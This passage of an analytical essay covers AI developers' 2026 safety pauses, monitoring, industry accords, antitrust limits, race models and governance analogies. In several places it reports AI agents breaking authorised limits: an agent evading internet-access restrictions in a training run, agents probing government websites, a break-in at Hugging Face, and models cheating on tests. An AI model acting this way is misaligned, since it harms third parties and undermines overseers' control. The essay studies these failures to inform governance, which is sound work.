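| November 30 | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop later ones | 14 days |

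OpenAI also added monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. Anthropic has built a similar tool.

Anthropic used its August pause to install monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic also briefly stopped its in-house cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

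OpenAI paused in September after something had gone wrong, but news agencies disagree about what it was. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI made it before releasing the model to the public. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November 19, so customers who expected a new model in October waited only weeks. GPT-6.2's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests suggests that OpenAI made substantive changes, although cheating on a test is not quite the same as exceeding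 authorised limits.

### The announcements of November 30

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He wrote that, unlike the earlier pauses, this one did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

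Mathur reports that Amodei also said Anthropic had repaired over 18,000 internal security flaws. The repairs show how the company used the time, though many of the flaws could have been trivial. They also mean that Anthropic had been building frontier models on systems with thousands of unfixed flaws.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since most of the agents involved ran a model that OpenAI had never released. Delaying training or internal use addresses that danger more directly. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'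 on AI*.

Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and it may lengthen the wait over time. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Amodei worries that this process could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He recommends that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

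Anthropic has been releasing a new version about every 70 to 84 days. If it develops models at the same pace, a 60- to 90-day wait would keep each model out of development work for most or all of the time before its successor arrived. A 14-day wait takes up at most a fifth of that time, and researchers can keep using the previous model meanwhile.

The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before building a model beyond the next threshold. They suggested defining thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the model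 does. OpenAI will publish its perplexity figures over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

The idea of shared thresholds came from a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The proposal depends more on action across the industry than on OpenAI acting alone. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) jokingly wished there were someone who could do something about the pace. The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already paused twice, and another pause by OpenAI alone would not have stopped anyone else.

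### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed this direction within nine hours.

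Companies have made the most progress on the first step because each can take it alone. Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices in October, and OpenAI has let in four groups. METR's finding about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development shows that evaluators can tell the public something useful.

The evaluators' access may be narrower than Amodei promised, though. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that they aren't getting the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He still considers the commitment excellent.

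The third step faces political opposition. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He now puts that lead at six to twelve months, which would leave room for several delays as long as Anthropic's.

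### The White House accord and the standards body

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance, but the government can't enforce it in court.

The companies met officials on December 3 to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They are also supposed to announce by then how their controls will keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, roughly what happened in the summer's break-ins. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for the controls, so auditors could start work before those standards exist. The board committees "will aim to" meet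 by the same date.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it is working with Anthropic and Google on the industry body they have discussed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now hope to launch the body without the government by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

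Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA has powers that a purely voluntary body would lack. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without legal backing would have to persuade companies such as Meta and SpaceX to join. If a company refused, the body could not keep it out of the market.

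### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. But if a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they may weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

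The legal risk of an agreement therefore depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow development, which looks like a limit on output, with joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. Joint investment is much safer in court but wouldn't give Amodei the coordinated slowdown he wants.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

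Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a more cooperative official view. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. One of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, thinks legitimate work on safety and security needs no antitrust exemption. In 2014, the government issued guidance reassuring companies about sharing information on cyber threats, and it could do the same for dangerous flaws in AI models. But such guidance wouldn't clearly cover an agreement about when to train or release models, and it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

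Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that antitrust lawyers disagree on whether a joint slowdown would be illegal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by emphasising the slowdown instead of shared safety procedures.

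Regulators are wary when companies meet to discuss a minimum standard, because the companies can end up agreeing not to exceed it. In Europe, several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. In November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law, covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Regulators could block the training as well as the release of a dangerous model. But Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after his first essay, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

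### What departing staff said

The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that before Amodei published his September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing. He warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which suggests he was sincere.

Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", but he agreed that this was no longer enough.

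Current employees have raised similar concerns. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. In a November essay, Amodei confirmed part of this reporting, including that Anthropic had delayed its releases.

These employees know things that outsiders don't, so their agreement deserves some weight. But people who resign or talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Coxon's charge also concerns the companies' general direction and doesn't establish that haste caused any particular break-in.

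### Did self-regulation work?

One argument that self-regulation held up is that the companies made sacrifices voluntarily. No American law required OpenAI to pause training in September or Anthropic to delay its next model in November. OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its rivals because of its six-week delay.

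Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies have strong reasons to fix their models themselves, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument is good for hazards that affect customers but weaker for the break-ins, because the victims were other organisations and some of the models involved weren't for sale. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or another government order probably mattered more.

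Critics reply that the companies acted only after accidents. This is true of the August and September pauses, but other industries have also acted late. Coal mines, for example, became safer after a disaster at another mine in their state. Anthropic's November delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are partial exceptions, but both came after months of bad publicity, so it is unclear from them whether either company would have been as careful without the summer's incidents.

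The slowdowns are also easy to reverse. Anthropic will decide in January whether its own safeguards are good enough to start training, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Evaluators can now disagree publicly, within the limits of their agreements, but they can't stop a training run.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic adopted 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90, and the gap is probably a rough indication of how much competition restrains even a company that wants to slow down.

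The remaining charge is that safety rules would protect the leading companies from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but companies building small specialised models can't. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they didn't, their appeals would prove to be a bid for capture. OpenAI paused its training within two weeks, and Anthropic has since delayed its own.

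Some of Amodei's proposals would be easier for large companies to afford, and his request for an antitrust exemption makes suspicion reasonable. But a 60- to 90-day wait before using a new frontier model would mainly burden the companies that build such models. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. Sacks's criticism is strongest where a rule would apply to small developers, so its strength depends largely on whether Congress exempts them, as California did when it limited its main duties to the largest developers.

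## How far the industrial evidence carries over to AI developers

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023 and had their first serious run of accidents in 2026, so most of the evidence on self-regulated safety under growth still comes from older industries. That evidence applies to AI only where the same causes are at work. For example, a higher copper price makes mines more dangerous partly because the ore that goes unmined during an hour of training is worth more. This cause would be irrelevant to AI if testing a model never delayed its sale.

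| Mechanism | What must be true of AI developers | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precautions cost more in a boom | Tests delay sales, or safeguards use computing that customers would pay for | Yes, but nobody knows how strongly |
| Financial slack pays for safety | Developers have spare money, and money can buy safety | Partly |
| New hires dilute experience | Experience prevents accidents, and growth lowers its average level | Unknown |
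| Free riding | Outsiders can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones | Yes |
| Weak outside checks | The people who check depend on the companies they check | Yes |
| Drift | Staff come to accept breaches because nothing bad has followed | Partly |

### Costs, cash and experience

Tests delay a model's release, and monitoring takes up computing that could serve customers. Both cost a developer more when demand is high, as precautions do in a mine. But a mine that stops for a day loses that day's output, while a developer that delays a new model keeps selling the old one. The developer loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought, plus any customers who leave for a faster rival. Because the leading developers are a few months apart, losing customers may well be the bigger worry.

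This effect would be harder to measure in AI than in the mines, where the price of one metal could rise while the prices of others did not. The leading AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a rise in demand affects all of them at once and leaves no comparison group.

Financial slack is a weaker protection for AI developers than it was for mines. Developers can raise enormous sums, but they spend heavily on computing to keep up with one another, so even fast-growing revenue may leave little to spare. Money also buys them less safety. A mine can order safer hoisting cables, and a developer can hire security engineers and outside testers, but a proven method for keeping a highly capable agent within its authorised limits still has to be invented. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies underinvest in such research because the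 costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others.

In metal mines, injuries after a price rise increased most among recent hires. There seem to be no published figures on how experienced AI safety staff are, or on whether newer staff make more mistakes. Long service may also help less in AI, because the next model will be more capable than any an engineer has tested, whereas an experienced miner has seen many roofs like the one above him. Growth in capability could therefore make experience less useful even at a company that hired nobody.

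### Free riding and outside checks

AI developers share a reputation, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Trout counts the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry as one of the industry's collective action problems. A developer that skimps on tests keeps all the time it saves, but its competitors share the disgrace if something goes wrong. Published grades and independent tests help outsiders tell companies apart, but only as far as the companies disclose what they do. Economists could measure how much the developers share a reputation by how far other companies' stock prices fall after one has an accident, as they did for chemical firms.

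Outside checks on AI are weak in much the same way as early steamboat inspections, when boat owners paid the inspectors. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for external auditors, but according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it names no auditors, sets no technical standards for their tests, and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Each company can choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It also raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. That would give the accord some force, but a promise as vague as having "robust" controls is hard to break.

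Outsiders may also fall behind in expertise. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by building them, so the knowledge accumulates inside the companies. Embedded evaluators should slow this, since they can learn from the newest models too.

### The case that AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues also make the fullest argument that AI developers are drifting as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. They cite Challenger for production pressure and the false assurance that comes from earlier successes, and the 737 MAX for the erosion of independent oversight. They write that operators at Three Mile Island had dealt with minor faults for years through informal workarounds, so the people who could have acted didn't find out how the plant really behaved. They call this "structural secrecy", because the division of labour can hide information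 without anyone meaning to.

They find all four problems at AI developers. Commercial and national rivalry puts pressure on safety staff, and companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe. Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, and the companies enforce their own frameworks.

The evidence for structural secrecy is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues rely partly on safety researchers who resigned and criticised their employers in public. One of them, Jan Leike, was an OpenAI executive who led its alignment research until May 2024, so his concerns presumably reached the company's leaders. His departure is better evidence of production pressure than of structural secrecy. False assurance depends on nothing having visibly gone wrong, so it has become harder to sustain since the break-ins of 2026.

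Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof that AI developers are lowering their safety standards. A company that rewrites its safety framework may be doing that or learning from experience, and the resignations fit either explanation. They also accept that an AI model's faults are harder to measure than damage to a rubber seal, and that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. They think awareness isn't enough to prevent drift if the organisation that produces it stays the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

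One useful test that has been proposed is to look at what prompts companies to change their safety frameworks. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. The best-known changes so far give mixed evidence. OpenAI's 2025 clause about less careful rivals and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause were both responses to competition, while OpenAI's stricter monitoring followed the attack on Hugging Face. A proper test would have to classify every revision, not just the best-known ones.

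### Differences that could break the comparison

Nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI as economists can for mines. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, from car crashes to biased hiring, but it doesn't measure exposure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that there is also no agreed scale for the capabilities of AI systems or for people's capacity to control them. In the metal mines, a doubling of the metal's price raised the injury rate by roughly a tenth, and a decline in safety of that size at AI developers would go undetected.

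AI accidents also hurt different people than mining accidents do. The victims in a mine are mostly miners, and their injuries cost the owner money. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other public bodies. These are opinions about the future, not measurements, but they fit the break-ins of 2026, whose victims were other organisations.

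An AI accident resembles chemical pollution more than a chemical explosion in that the developer bears little of the harm. That is discouraging, because Responsible Care didn't reduce its members' pollution. The resemblance is imperfect because people often can't trace pollution to one plant, while investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI within days.

Mining another ton of ore mostly carries the same dangers as mining the last one, but a more capable AI model can do harm that its predecessor couldn't, so what developers learn also goes out of date sooner. Airlines became safer partly because their lessons stayed useful. A confusing approach to Washington remained dangerous for later crews, so one pilot's warning could protect many others. When an AI company releases a new version every ten to twelve weeks, its researchers may still be studying a model's behaviour after it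 has gone out of use. Lessons about the surrounding equipment should last longer. A well-sealed test environment is useful for any model, although a more capable one may find a gap that earlier ones missed.

A reactor with a serious fault stops producing electricity, which gave the new owners of nuclear plants a good commercial reason to prevent faults. An AI model that breaks into someone's computers during a test can keep answering customers' questions. Its developer loses sales only if customers leave, a government steps in, or the company decides to stop selling the model. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 caused such a loss. If developers expected such an order whenever a model was unsafe, the encouraging evidence from nuclear power would be much more relevant to them.

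One difference favours AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or repair it for every user at once, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

### A model of the race

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, with both scoring 3.49 on a five-point scale. None of the older industries had a race in which finishing first might decide everything, so researchers have turned to formal models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later studies build on.

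In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

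The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. An example is two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If both choose the same safety level s and one then lowers its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so the team gains sε. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 1/2. Both teams therefore keep cutting precautions until s = 1/2, where the risk of disaster is 50%.

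For n uninformed teams, s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
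| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, information about rivals' capability does harm in the model. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1. This is worrying for AI because the leading developers publish their test scores and are close together. But the model doesn't cover outside evaluators who could confirm that a rival was keeping to a safety agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such agreements could let teams escape the equilibrium.

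The model doesn't include a market, but growth can affect it through e. If winning is worth 2, coming second is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, then losing is half as good as winning, so e is 0.5 and two uninformed teams run no risk. If growth makes winning worth 10 while second place is still worth 1, e rises to 0.9 and the risk of disaster rises to 44%. But if growth raises the value of second place in the same proportion, e and the risk stay the same. The effect of a boom on safety therefore depends on whether the market has room for several successful companies. At the moment it apparently does, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned billions while competing.

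These percentages illustrate the direction of effects and are not forecasts. Real developers don't run a single race with one finish. Not every precaution slows them down either, because business customers presumably prefer agents that stay within their limits. The model also has no regulator. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every firm.

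Other models differ in who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the unsafe competitor does, while in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), everyone does, and the competitors race however large the catastrophe might be. A company that expects a rival to go ahead may see little to gain by waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, on the grounds that it makes opponents more likely to race and that its rewards may be smaller than they look.

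### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play an AI race game online. Each player acted as a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

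The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

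The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

The rules of the game may explain some of these results. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once was enough to win. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, that single choice carried only a 10% risk and raised the expected payoff to about 99 units. In the group with a 60% maximum, it raised the payoff to about 103, so a player who wanted only to edge ahead had little reason to play differently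 in the two groups. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe at no risk, which is a different motive from fear of falling behind. An AI developer that is far behind can still cause an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the game was short and simple, that the risk fell only on the player who took it, and that every player had a competitor. With no solo players for comparison, the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. The players were also online volunteers, not executives with boards and lawyers.

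Still, AI developers seem to respond to rivals much as the players did. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals puts the same strategy in writing. Rivals can also encourage safety, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same within days.

### A peer body like the nuclear industry's

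Several writers want AI developers to copy INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, makes the case in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He separates two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break binding rules, and argues that INPO succeeded by concentrating on learning.

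AI meets one of INPO's conditions. A few companies control most of the frontier market, so a small body could cover most of it. But nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete with one another, and they could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. AI developers compete fiercely, and Victor doubts that many would lend key employees to a peer body or risk exposing their trade secrets. But he thinks enough good engineers worry about AI to staff such a body if it pays well. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expects it to need a lot of money, mostly from the industry. That funding would pay for experts but wouldn't make the body independent of the industry.

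Nuclear utilities policed one another because an accident at one plant could close them all. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another too, but mainly because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. This gives each company a reason to want common rules, but also a reason to race until those rules are in place. The American government seems unlikely to shut down every frontier model after one company's accident while it is competing with China, and a careful developer might even gain the careless one's customers.

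INPO also needed a regulator behind it, as the shutdown at Peach Bottom showed. Bhardwaj agrees that private coordination works only when public authority backs it. Victor fears the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly. The order against Claude Fable 5 suggests this is too pessimistic. However, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without government oversight.

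Victor's proposal would also leave some developers out at first. INPO covers every commercial reactor in the country, but Victor would start with the big companies working in the United States and expand later. That is practical, but it would let the largest firms write the first rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, CNA reports.

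A peer body for AI is therefore more likely to succeed at sharing lessons than at disciplining its members. A company gives away few commercial secrets by explaining how its agents escaped from a test, and the warning helps all its competitors. Barkett and colleagues recommend no-fault incident reports, like those airline pilots send to NASA, and independent investigators like the NTSB, neither of which would require developers to judge one another.

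### Mutual insurance

Insurance could supply some of the missing discipline. Trout proposes that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover the leading developers' catastrophic risks. He argues that insurance improves safety most where accidents are catastrophic and the victims aren't customers, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent such accidents. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund his research.

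Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Whether it improves safety overall depends on how well the insurer inspects its policyholders and adjusts their premiums. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or helped clients comply only on paper and hide information. A single mutual insurer would have no rivals to undercut. Its members would also share the cost of one another's accidents, which would recreate some of the mutual dependence that nuclear utilities had.

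Developers probably won't set this up on their own, so Trout wants the law to require the insurance. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurer. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, which they mostly buy from the industry's mutual insurer.

Pricing is the hardest part of insuring AI developers, because insurers have no accident rate to work from. Boiler insurers could count explosions and inspect the metal. The lack of a rate doesn't necessarily rule out insurance, since the nuclear mutual also covers accidents too rare to count and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. But an AI mutual would need grades it could trust, so it would depend on a peer body or government inspectors to grade developers well.

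A mutual of only a few developers could also never pool enough money to cover the worst cases. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. If the mutual's cover stopped well below that, its premiums would give members little reason to prevent the largest disasters.
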